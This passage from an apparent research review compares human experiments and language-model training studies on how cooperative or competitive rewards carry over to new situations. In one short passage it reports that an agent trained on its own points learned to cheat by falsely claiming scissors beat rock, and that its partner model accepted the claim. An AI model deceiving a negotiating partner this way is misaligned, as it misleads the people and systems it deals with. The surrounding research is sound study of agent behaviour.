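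Players kept their own points in both versions, so w was always 0. The versions differed in whether a partner could make cooperation worthwhile by returning it. Suppose two players have been cooperating and earning 4 points each per round. One then defects, and in every later round both defect and earn 1 point each.

| | Long games | Short games |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain from defecting | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
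| Expected number of later rounds | 7 | 1/7 |
| Expected loss in those rounds | 7 × 3 = 21 | 1/7 × 3 ≈ 0.4 |

Players cooperated more in the long games, where defecting is a bad move, than in the short games, where it is a good one. In the second of two experiments, they cooperated 58% of the time in the long games and 22% in the short ones.

After less than twenty minutes of this, everyone made several one-off decisions with anonymous partners who could not reciprocate later. In a dictator game, a player divides 100 points with someone who has no say. In a trust game, one player can send points to another, the experimenters triple them, and the recipient decides how many to return. The table shows results from the first experiment.

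| Decision | After long games | After short games |
|---|---|---|
| Share given away in the dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Share returned in the trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Points that senders expected back, out of 150 | 48 | 33 |

Players from the long games expected others to treat them better, but that can't explain their giving in the dictator game, where the recipient does nothing. They might still have been generous because they thought better of recipients who had just played the same cooperative games. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the test online with 237 Americans, whose recipients had not played at all. They gave away 27.4% after long games and 16.5% after short ones.

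In the second laboratory experiment, players could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Players who had been in the long games spent more to do this. Across the experiments, players from the long games also agreed more strongly that most people can be trusted.

The first experiment had only 96 players in six sessions, and the players in each session all played the same version together, so one unusually selfish session could have affected the result. The online replication makes that explanation less likely. But every player played either the long games or the short ones, and no comparison group skipped both, so we can't tell whether the long games made people more generous or the short games made them less so.

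### Who carried the habit over

Peysakhovich and Rand explain the results with the social heuristics hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people turn behaviour that usually benefits them into a rule of thumb, which they apply without thinking, even where it doesn't help. Someone who stops to think is more likely to notice these exceptions.

To test this, the researchers gave players three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks when a patch of mould covered half a loaf, if it doubles every day and covers the whole loaf in twelve days. The right answer is eleven days, but many people say six. The 65 players who got at least one puzzle wrong gave more after the long games than after the short ones. For the 31 who got all three right, the type of game made no clear difference. Punishment and trust followed the same pattern.

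This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to be reflective. Players who solve puzzles well may also be better at mathematics or more familiar with experiments. The group also had only 31 players, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

People may rely on rules of thumb because thinking takes effort, but a network could learn a similar rule because its training never rewarded it for telling situations apart.

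### Generosity without punishment

Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), in *From good institutions to good norms*, replaced the partner's response with a central inspector. They had 516 Americans play ten rounds online in groups of three. In each round, every player received 140 points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the program multiplied by 1.2 or 1.5 and divided equally. In most groups, the program also inspected each player with a probability between 5% and 20%, and took 1.5 points from an inspected player for every point held back.

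Inspections raised contributions from 46% of the points to about 83%. Players from the inspected groups then gave 32.4% to a stranger in a dictator game, while the others gave 25.3%. They also spent 28.4% of their points to punish a selfish stranger, compared with 25.6% for the others, but that difference could easily be chance.

Peysakhovich and Rand did find more punishment, possibly because their players had practised it. In a long game, players can punish a partner's defection by defecting in return, whereas in the inspected groups the program did the punishing. If people carry over what they have practised, only playing long games should make them readier to punish.

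A player earned more in a given round by holding back than by contributing to the fund. Holding back a point gained them at least 0.5 points, because they kept the point and lost at most 0.5 from their share of the fund. The expected fine was smaller, at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. People contributed anyway, perhaps because they disliked being caught or hoped to keep their partners contributing. They therefore carried over what they had been doing, even though it had not earned them the most in each round. A network trained for long enough on these payoffs might learn to hold back, and would then have no generous habit to carry over.

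### Short-lived effects and null results

Carry-over between games often fades quickly. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments, by Duffy and Ochs (2009) and by Fréchette and Yuksel (2013), in which the rules of a repeated prisoner's dilemma changed so that cooperation was no longer in a player's interest. Players showed signs of extra cooperation in their first decisions after the change, but cooperation soon fell to a very low level.

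This human result gives little reason to expect the same in a deployed agent, because the players kept receiving payoffs under the new rules and learned from them. An agent with fixed parameters can adapt only if its input includes the results of its earlier choices and it uses them. Without those results, its carry-over may not shrink over repeated decisions.

The habit may also be narrower than Peysakhovich and Rand's results suggest. D'Adda, Capraro and Tavoni (2015), in *The not so gentle push*, induced people to give more in one dictator game and then had them play either another dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma. The extra giving did not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. It carried over to the second dictator game, but only when the researchers had used incentives or regulation, not when they had changed the default choice or told people about social norms.

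Other experiments that Peysakhovich and Rand review also had mixed results. Bohnet and Huck (2004) found that earlier repeated play did not affect how people played a later one-off trust game. Herz and Taubinsky (2013) found that trading in a highly competitive market caused a large and lasting drop in people's concern for fairness.

What carries over may depend on whether the first stage uses rewards or penalties. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found that monetary penalties produced the highest contributions to a group fund while they were in force. After the researchers withdrew the incentives, contributions stayed up longer among people who had received rewards. They interpret this as delayed reciprocity, in which people repay earlier good treatment. There is no obvious reason to expect a network in training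 to reciprocate in this way.

Dutcher (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, describes an experiment by Buser and Dreber (2016) in which people cooperated less after competing with each other. They also cooperated less when the prizes went to people at random, so unequal prizes, rather than the contest, may have caused the drop. An experiment on agents could include the same control by giving some of them random bonuses during training.

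### Years in a fishing crew

Some jobs impose one goal structure for decades, whereas laboratory games last minutes. *Ode to the sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2014) compared fishing villages on the coast of Brazil with villages on a lake about 50 kilometres away. At sea, waves and currents require large boats and heavy nets, so men fish in crews and share the catch. On the lake, each fisherman works alone in a small boat. Incomes in the two places were about the same.

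In the study, 102 sea fishermen and 219 lake fishermen played several games for substantial sums. The table gives the average share of the available points.

| Decision | Sea | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a stranger in a trust game | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| Returned in a trust game | 43.5% | 32.6% |
| Offered to someone who could reject the split | 39.8% | 27.9% |
| Contributed to a group fund | 41.8% | 35.4% |
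| Donated to an orphanage outside the community | 45.7% | 38.3% |

The sea fishermen were more generous than the lake fishermen even to children who had nothing to do with fishing. But they were no more willing to reject a low offer, which punishes the person who made it. On average, the sea fishermen accepted any offer above 12.9% of the points, and the lake fishermen accepted any above 13.9%. This resembles Stagnaro and colleagues' result, in which generosity carried over but punishment did not.

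The main alternative explanation is self-selection, since cooperative men may choose to work in crews. The researchers did not meet anyone who had moved between the two places, and few fishermen had visited the other one. About a fifth of the lake fishermen had moved to their village after they began fishing, but excluding such men barely changed the results. Lake fishermen who left within four years had been about as cooperative as those who stayed.

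Gneezy and colleagues also tested women from the villages who did not fish. Lake women donated 27% of their points to charity and sea women 24.1%. If a general difference between the communities explained the men's behaviour, it should probably have affected the women too. But the comparison included only 54 women, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The study has other weaknesses that recruiting more fishermen would not fix. It covered only three villages on the coast and eight on the lake, so other differences between those places could have affected the results. About a quarter of the lake participants were women, compared with under 2% of the coastal participants. On an index combining most of the games, the raw gap between the two groups was 8.1 points, and it fell to 5.9 after the researchers controlled for sex, age, education and income.

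Comparing people with different amounts of work experience helps to separate learning from selection. According to Gneezy and colleagues, a companion study by Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013) found that lake fishermen were more willing than sea fishermen to compete individually, but not in teams. The difference emerged with work experience, as expected if the work made lake fishermen more competitive. It could also have emerged without anyone changing, if some of the less competitive lake fishermen gave up fishing.

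*Where do social preferences come from?* (2015) reports a similar pattern among fishermen who regularly divide their catch. Crews with more generous sharing rules at work also shared more in an experiment, and the link was stronger for men who had worked under their crew's rule longer.

The lake fishermen's work was individualistic, since nobody paid them for beating a neighbour. Yet they were more willing to compete than men who worked in crews. This may be because they all drew on the same shrinking stock of fish, so a neighbour's catch could reduce their own. Leibo and colleagues' apple gatherers faced the same problem.

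### From competition to cooperation

A developer who trains agents competitively to build skill may want to switch to a shared reward before deployment. In *Cutthroat cooperation*, Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2006) found that switching from competitive to cooperative rewards is harder for human teams than the reverse. Teams that made this switch decided faster but less accurately than other cooperative teams, and in this they resembled competitive teams. They also shared less information, which partly explained their lower accuracy.

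The problem does not affect every kind of cooperation. Duffy and Ochs found that players who had been meeting random partners in a prisoner's dilemma began to cooperate as soon as they got fixed partners. A player in that game can show goodwill with one visible move, but members of a team that pools information have to both volunteer what they know and believe what former rivals tell them.

A later paper, also titled *Cutthroat cooperation*, tested whether discussing team roles could help teams adapt to the cooperative reward. As predicted, teams that discussed their roles adapted better. Telling people that they now share a reward may not be enough if they still don't know what they need from each other.

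### Teammates and strangers

The fishermen's donations suggest that people can extend cooperative habits to outsiders. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) found a much narrower effect. The Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq, and many of them suspected that their Muslim neighbours had helped the group. Mousa organised amateur football leagues for displaced people and randomly assigned each Christian team three extra players, either all Muslim or all Christian.

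After two months, Christians with Muslim teammates behaved differently towards Muslims in football than other Christians did. The table shows how much more likely they were to show each behaviour, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Difference |
|---|---|
| Agree to join a mixed team next season | +13 |
| Vote for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 |
| Train with Muslims six months later | +49 |

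The last figure is partly a result of players staying with the same teammates, but 15% of the mixed teams also recruited new Muslim players. Outside football, Mousa found no clear effects. Christians from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to attend a mixed social event or use a voucher at a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, and they felt no more comfortable about having Muslim neighbours. As in Lowe's cricket leagues, sharing a team improved relations between players, but here the improvement did not extend far beyond the league.

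The behaviours outside football were also harder. Voting for another player took no effort, while visiting the restaurant meant a 40-minute drive to Mosul, a city that many Christians feared. Under the helping rule, a small positive w is enough for a favour that takes no effort, but it may not be enough for a difficult one. Mousa's players could therefore have become slightly more favourable to all Muslims and still stayed away from Mosul. Their attitudes to Muslim neighbours didn't change, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

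Success also seemed to matter, since players on mixed teams that reached the final became more tolerant towards Muslim strangers as well. Mousa treats this result as exploratory, and success may not be the cause, because teams that get along well may also win more often.

A school trial tested whether the effects of cooperative lessons carry over to the rest of school life. Van Ryzin and Roseth randomly assigned 15 middle schools in the Pacific Northwest of the United States to use cooperative learning or to wait. Blueprints' *Cooperative Learning*, an entry in a register of youth programmes, describes surveys of up to 1,890 pupils at four points over two years. According to the entry, pupils in the cooperative schools reported less bullying, fewer emotional problems, closer relationships with their peers and drinking less alcohol.

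Less bullying suggests that what pupils learned in lessons affected how they behaved elsewhere. But they met the same classmates in both places, and the surveys took place while the programme was still running. The trial is therefore evidence that the effects carry over to new situations with familiar people, but it doesn't show whether they extend to strangers or last after the cooperative structure ends. The pupils also rated their own behaviour, and the programme's developer ran the trial. As in other studies of cooperative learning, the lessons may also have taught pupils how to get along.

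### Predictions for agents

If agents also carry over what usually pays, their behaviour in an unfamiliar situation should depend on how often cooperation paid in training. Take the earlier favour, which raises the helper's reward by 2 at w = 1 and lowers it by 4 at w = −1. Suppose training mixes both kinds of game, and nothing in the input tells the agent which it is playing. If a fraction q of the games are cooperative, the average change is

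2q − 4(1 − q) = 6q − 4.

| Cooperative games in training | Average change from helping |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1 |
| 60% | −0.4 |
| 80% | +0.8 |

Helping raises an agent's average reward only if more than two thirds of the games are cooperative. Group-relative training could lower that threshold. If every attempt in a group plays the same kind of game, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain of 2 from helping in a cooperative game count about as much as the loss of 4 in a competitive one. Training should then favor the behavior that suits the more common kind of game, so agents trained on 60% cooperative games would learn to help. A developer could check this by training agents on the same games with both methods.

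An agent trained with the current w in its prompt doesn't need one habit for all games. The social heuristics hypothesis suggests that developers could test such agents after training by removing w from the prompt and checking whether those trained on more cooperative games help more often. Peysakhovich and Rand's puzzle result suggests that carry-over would be weaker when a language model works out the payoffs in writing before it acts. That prediction could fail if training has shaped the written reasoning in the same way as the actions.

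The order effect could appear in networks even without distrust between former rivals. Suppose that after competitive training, one agent shares a useful fact in 5% of episodes and its partner acts on the facts it receives 5% of the time. When the reward becomes cooperative, sharing earns something only if both happen, in 0.25% of episodes. Now suppose that after cooperative training both rates are 95%, and the reward becomes competitive. The first agent withholds a fact in 5% of episodes, and this changes the result in 95% of those, or 4.75% of all episodes. Useful evidence for the move to competition therefore appears nineteen times as often as evidence for the move to cooperation.

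To test for this, a developer needs agents trained only under the final structure for comparison. Otherwise, an agent that ends with cooperative training may share more just because that training was more recent. Suppose agents with only cooperative training share 80% of their facts, and agents that moved from competition to cooperation share 60%. Suppose also that agents with only competitive training share 20%, and agents that moved from cooperation to competition share 25%. The 20-point shortfall is larger than the 5-point surplus, which would match the human pattern. If the explanation above is right, the shortfall should shrink when the prompt tells each agent which facts its partner needs and will use, much as discussing roles helped the human teams.

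Studies of people conflict on how far behavior carries over to situations unlike the original one, partly because researchers changed several things at once. In Mousa's study, the restaurant visit differed from the football league in the people involved, the activity and the cost. An experiment on agents can change these one at a time.

| Test after training | What changes |
|---|---|
| the same favour for an unfamiliar agent in the same task | the partner |
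| the same favour for a former teammate in a new task | the task |
| a favour with a higher cost for a former teammate in the same task | the cost |
| a chance to pay to punish an agent that refuses to help others | the kind of behaviour |

As in the earlier test for hostility, the prompts should state that each agent now keeps its own score, and the developer should vary how much an agent gives up to help. If agents resemble the people in most of these studies, they should help former teammates more than strangers in new tasks. They should also be no more willing to punish, unless they practiced punishing during training.

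## What trained language models carry over into new situations

Researchers test carry-over in language models by training a model in one game, fixing its parameters, and then changing its partner, the game or the whole setting. Cooperation learned in training often continues with a new partner and sometimes in a new game. Evidence on settings far from training is more limited, and little of it compares goal structures.

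### One game, two rewards

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to play the game Trust-and-Split with copies of itself. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then simultaneously say how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players then see the hands and the requests.

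The players earn most if both are honest and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That player gets 100 points and the other gets none, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each. A player then earns 50 points with a winning hand and 5 with a losing one, an average of 27.5.

One version of the training rewarded each agent for its own points (w = 0), and another rewarded it for both players' points added together (w = 1). Agents that trained on their own points learned to tell the truth about their hands and then ask for all the coins anyway, and they averaged 27.5 points. Agents that trained on the summed points learned to let the player with the winning hand take the coins, and they averaged 49.9.

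Training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on their own points also produced greedy play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game of dividing hats, books and balls. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated to some extent at first but stopped as training went on, so starting out cooperative did not prevent an individualistic reward from making the models greedy.

### Cooperators among defectors

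Piche and colleagues then froze the agents' parameters and paired agents that had been trained in different ways. Advantage Alignment, the third training method in the table, makes an agent's cooperation depend on how the game has gone so far.

| First agent and second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| own points, own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| summed points, summed points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
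| summed points, own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, summed points | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents with the summed reward kept cooperating with partners that took everything they could. They had trained only with copies of themselves, so they had never needed to respond to that behavior.

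These agents acted correctly under the reward they were trained on. Suppose an agent has the losing hand and its partner asks for all ten coins. If the agent gives way, the two earn 100 points between them. If it also asks for everything, they earn 55. At w = 1, giving way is better however greedy the partner is. But a company that sends the agent to negotiate receives only the agent's own points, so it would be better off with an agent that refused.

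The agents lost even more than this reasoning predicts. An agent that asks for all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one would average 25 points against a greedy partner. These agents averaged 17.5, so they probably sometimes asked for too few coins even when the coins were worth more to them.

Unconditional cooperation also gives a selfish partner no reason to change. Against an agent that always follows the honest rule, a partner averages 50 points by cooperating and 52.5 by always asking for everything. If the partner is still learning from its own points, its training will push it towards always asking for everything.

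### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment starts from the agent's own results and adds a term for the partner's. Leaving out a discount on older rounds, the weight that training gives to the agent's move in a round is

own advantage + β × (sum of own advantages in earlier rounds) × partner's advantage.

A player's advantage in a round measures how much more it earned from that point on than in comparable games. The number β sets the strength of the added term. The weight on the partner is now β times the agent's earlier results instead of w, so it is positive when the game has gone well for the agent and negative when it has gone badly.

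Suppose giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, and β is 1. The agent's earlier advantages sum to +2 in one game and −2 in another.

| Training objective | Weight on giving after good rounds | Weight on giving after bad rounds |
|---|---|---|
| own points | −1 | −1 |
| summed points | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Advantage Alignment | −1 + 2 × 3 = 5 | −1 − 2 × 3 = −7 |

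Only Advantage Alignment teaches the agent to give when its partner plays fair and refuse when its partner is greedy. The formula is derived from the assumption that the partner favours moves it expects to earn more. If the agent helps after fair moves and refuses after greedy ones, fair moves earn the partner more, so it will tend to choose them. Training requires both players' advantages, but the finished agent responds only to what it can see.

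Agents trained in this way played roughly tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 2.96 points a round with each other, just under the 3 points for mutual cooperation. Agents trained without the added term averaged 1.0, the score for mutual defection. In the game with hats, books and balls, a greedy player beat a fixed program that always cooperated by 141.7 points to 68.3, but beat the Advantage Alignment agents by only 86.5 to 82.0.

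These agents also took advantage of the unconditional cooperators they met, which is partly why they earned more than those partners did. Their objective still included their own points, so they had little reason not to exploit a partner that never retaliated.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against partners with fixed parameters. An agent trained on its own points learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, because no other strategy scored higher. Against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to a low level of reasoning, the same kind of agent learned to cheat. It sometimes argued that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this.

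The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. The tests also changed only the partner, not the game, so they don't show whether an agent that gives up coins when its partner has the winning hand would also share a file with a stranger.

### From one game to others

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) changed the game between training and testing. They trained Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mainly against a program that played tit-for-tat. In the prompt, they called the moves "action1" and "action2" and told the model not to explain its reasoning.

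Tennant and colleagues compared several rewards. One was the model's own points. Another, which they call utilitarian, was the sum of both players' points. A third, which they call deontological, ignored the points and consisted only of a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

The model rewarded for its own points learned to defect. This was a poor strategy against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns 1. Training probably credited each move only with the points from that round, and in a single round defecting always earns one more point than cooperating.

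Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other two-player games, with new names for the moves and a partner that moved at random. The model with the deontological reward kept to its rule and almost never defected after its partner cooperated, although it mostly defected after its partner defected.

The model trained on the summed reward cooperated almost all the time, even in a game where the total is highest when players choose the other move. In the prisoner's dilemma, where it was trained, always cooperating maximises the total. Training therefore rewarded "always cooperate" and "maximise the total" equally, and the model learned the first, simpler rule. A developer would have been wrong to assume that this model, trained at w = 1, would choose whichever move gave the highest total for everyone.

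The models may have learned an even simpler rule, such as choosing the move with the lower number. In the new games, "action3" meant cooperating and "action4" meant defecting, so a model following that rule would also have appeared to cooperate. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original names, the models' behaviour changed. The models also tended to choose the same names as before in unrelated prompts that contained no payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's earlier action. A test for a cooperative disposition therefore needs to shuffle the names and order of the moves.

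Some models trained for 500 episodes on a reward for their own points, then for another 500 on a moral reward. They became more cooperative after the switch, but by the end of training they were still less cooperative than models that had received the moral reward throughout. In later tests the two groups played similarly. Human teams find it hard to move from competitive to cooperative rewards, but this experiment is only loosely comparable because the first reward was individualistic and the models that switched had half as much training on the moral reward.

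### Learning to cooperate from examples

Carry-over was much stronger in a study that used no reward. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a large model, Kimi-K2, play a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, in which each team's members discuss what to do and then vote. Kimi-K2 played 10,000 games set in stories about subjects such as climate policy and vaccine sharing. The researchers kept only the examples in which it voted to cooperate and justified this by everyone's welfare, whatever the other team had done. They removed examples that argued for retaliation and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to imitate the examples that remained.

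One trained agent among four untrained teammates raised the team's rate of cooperation in new stories from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the trained agent could state its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%, so most of its influence came from its arguments.

Hsing and colleagues then put the model into Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents move around a grid and collect sugar and spice. An agent dies if it runs out of either. Half the agents use up sugar quickly and half use up spice quickly, so they need to trade, but an agent can agree to a trade and then withhold what it promised. The researchers compared a population of trained agents with an untrained population. Every agent's prompt described it as a self-interested exploiter.

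| | Untrained agents | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a successful trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age, not starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

This is a large effect in a setting very different from a team vote, and it appeared even though the prompt pushed the agents towards exploitation. It is less clear whether the agents learned to care about others' results or only to notice when both sides can gain. Trading made them richer and kept them alive, so an exploiter with good judgement would have traded too. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving an agent a chance to help someone who can give nothing back.

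The trained agents in this comparison also met only other trained agents. In another experiment, Hsing and colleagues mixed them with untrained agents that had neutral prompts. Trades between the two kinds succeeded in 76% to 83% of encounters, compared with 30% to 38% between two neutral agents. But the trained agents in this experiment had prompts describing them as altruists, so the prompts may explain part of the difference.

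The content of the examples mattered, not just the extra training. Hsing and colleagues trained the same model on about 10,600 examples of general reasoning. Teams made up entirely of models trained this way cooperated in 31% of rounds in the team game, compared with 95.6% for teams trained on the cooperative examples. The researchers did not report this comparison for Sugarscape.

The model learned from selected examples, so the study can't show that a shared reward would have the same effect. The examples contained reasons, and a reason such as "we both lose if neither of us trusts the other" applies to both trading and voting. Tennant and colleagues' rewards made one of two labels more likely but gave the model no reason for choosing it. A shared reward for an agent that reasons in writing might have effects somewhere in between, since training would also reinforce whatever reasons the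 agent wrote before it cooperated.

A model trained without the examples of retaliation may learn to cooperate whatever the other side does, which could make it as easy to exploit as Piche and colleagues' summed-reward agents. The same method can also spread defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for defecting and placed it in a group of untrained Llama models, the group's cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

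### Self-interested and moral examples

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) calculated how two kinds of player would act in simple economic games, and compared copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained to imitate each kind. One player cared only about its own payoff. The other also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a principle from Kant.

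The difference between the two models carried over to dilemmas about driverless cars. Both answered that a car should save the larger number of people. The self-interested model expressed less willingness to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, while the moral model's answers stayed the same.

They also differed when they set prices as one of two competing sellers. Under prompts that emphasised competition, the self-interested model charged the price that standard theory predicts for two selfish sellers, and the moral model charged significantly less. Under prompts that subtly encouraged the sellers to keep prices high, both charged more than the competitive price, but the moral model still charged less than the self-interested one. The original GPT-4o charged the most, close to what a monopoly would.

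The moral model's low prices are surprising if it learned the formula behind its examples. A Kantian seller who considers only the two sellers' profits should choose the price that would be best if both charged it, which is the monopoly price. The model's prices moved in the other direction. It may have considered the customers too, or it may have learned from the wording of the examples to act as a moral person would. Either way, it carried over something broader than the calculation that produced its training data.

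### What ordinary post-training does to cooperation

Most deployed models have never trained with other agents under a shared or competitive reward. They have had ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it first to imitate good answers and then to learn from people's preferences or from rewards. This training can also change how the model treats other agents.

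*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of seven small open models from before post-training, after imitation, and after the later stage. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas with one another, and could see up to forty earlier rounds. Each cell of the table shows how often they cooperated, first under the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and then under the least favourable.

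| Game | Before post-training | After imitation | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| contributing to a group fund | 59.8%, 57.2% | 43.2%, 33.7% | 42.2%, 31.4% |
| giving points to two others | 54.3%, 54.3% | 15.9%, 13.4% | 11.7%, 8.7% |
| volunteering when one volunteer is enough | 80.6%, 70.2% | 51.9%, 42.3% | 46.0%, 33.8% |
| joining a project that needs enough members | 87.2%, 87.3% | 80.8%, 75.0% | 85.2%, 76.4% |

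Cooperation fell most in the giving game, where an agent always earns more in the current round by refusing to give. It fell least in the last game, where an agent gains by joining if enough others join. Most of the drop happened during imitation training, before any training on preferences or rewards, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to explain most of it.

The models may not have been very cooperative before post-training. In the giving game, they cooperated 54.3% of the time under both the best and the worst payoffs, which is close to the rate for a model that ignored the payoffs and chose at random. Post-training may therefore have both made them less generous and taught them to respond to the payoffs. Random choice can't explain the rates above 80% in the other games, although a preference for one of the labels might.

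Liu and colleagues also found that post-trained models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. When the visible history grew from two rounds to forty, cooperation fell by 8 percentage points in models trained by imitation and by 11 in models that had completed the later stage, but by only 1 in models without post-training. This may be because a single defection stays in view longer and provokes another, which the partner then sees.

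A single-decision test can therefore give the wrong impression of how a model behaves over time. When models made one decision about the group fund with no history, those from the last stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than those from the imitation stage, but over 200 rounds they contributed slightly less often.

Larger models from different companies also vary in how they respond to a partner. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had just cooperated or defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, much like tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated whatever its partner did, with rates of 2.1% and 1.0%. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a partner could do well against it by defecting.

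Models can therefore learn to reciprocate without anything like Advantage Alignment. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability. But companies don't fully disclose how their methods differ, and Affonso acknowledges that comparing their models can't identify the cause.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Li and Shirado and one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which models trained to reason at length cooperated less and free-rode more. But in *CoopEval*'s own experiments, all six recent models defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first.

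Defecting in these games is not good evidence of a selfish disposition, because the instructions gave the models selfish goals. A player with such a goal should defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and a model that reasons well is more likely to work this out.

The same models cooperated far more when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules, for example by letting players agree on payments in advance. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does. A developer can sometimes use such rules to get cooperation from agents that have no cooperative habit to carry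 over.

Another result could be read as evidence that newer models are still cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from 2025 and 2026 to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a simulation that started with equal numbers of each type and let the more successful strategies spread, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

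This shows that the cooperative strategies worked well, but it doesn't show that the models prefer to cooperate. A model that was bad at writing aggressive strategies would produce the same result. Aggressive strategies won most often for every model when they started with a two-thirds majority and one move in ten went wrong at random.

None of these comparisons varied the goal structure in training. The models differ in their data, training methods and instructions, so a low rate of cooperation can't be attributed to an individualistic reward. Piche and colleagues showed experimentally that such a reward can remove cooperation, but their result doesn't establish that this happened in these models.

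### How far moral training spreads

If training can make models less cooperative by accident, developers may want to teach better values deliberately, and they would need to know how well those values carry over to new situations. *MoralReason* (2025) used group-relative training to reward a model for following one school of ethics on written dilemmas. On dilemmas outside the training set, the model's score for duty-based ethics rose by 0.45, to 0.657. Training also worked for utilitarian ethics, but it did not work well for virtue ethics.

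This result shows carry-over to new cases of the same kind of task. The model still read a dilemma and chose an answer, and choosing badly earned it no reward. A model could learn to recognise what a school of ethics recommends without following those recommendations when it negotiates or writes code.

*Pedagogical Games* reports carry-over to situations that differ more from the training. A model trained with moral rewards on games that contained only numbers and no moral language took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only when the training used repeated games in which a group contributes to a common fund, and when the games were suitably difficult for the model. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not have this effect.

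One possible explanation is that two-player games are too easy to solve with a narrow rule. An agent can meet Tennant and colleagues' deontological standard by copying its partner's last move, but it can't apply that rule where there is no partner's move to copy. In a group, no single player's move determines what the agent should do, so training may favour a more general rule about its effect on the others. If so, researchers may be least likely to find a lasting disposition after two-player training.

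Practice in games can also make agents do worse. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, took agents through a series of increasingly complex games before a group-fund game in which players could punish one another. This practice lowered the agents' payoffs by 27.4%. An agent may apply lessons from one game that are wrong for the next, as Tennant and colleagues' model also did when it cooperated where it should not have.

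What models learned carried over broadly when the examples contained reasons and after some group games, but narrowly when a model only had to choose between two labels. These results don't support a simple rule that values spread widely or hardly at all. The studies used different models and tests, so the kind of training may not be the only explanation for the difference.

### The missing experiment

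To find out how a goal structure affects a model's behavior in new situations, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same task under cooperative, competitive and individualistic rewards, then test them in settings very different from that task. None of these studies did all of this. Piche and colleagues compared individualistic and cooperative rewards, but only within one game. Tennant and colleagues tested other games, but all were small and abstract. Neither study included a competitive reward.

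Adding a competitive reward to Trust-and-Split would not be enough, because agents would learn the same greedy behaviour under both rewards. A player with the losing hand does better by asking for all the coins at w = 0, since five coins are better than none, and also at w = −1, since this keeps coins from its partner. There would then be little reason to expect different dispositions afterwards.

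The training task therefore needs a different best move for each reward structure. Suppose an agent meets a new partner every round and can do a favour, do nothing, or sabotage the partner's work. As in the earlier examples, a favour takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 3, while sabotage takes 1 point from the agent and 3 from its partner. The best move is then a favour at w = 1, nothing at w = 0 and sabotage at w = −1.

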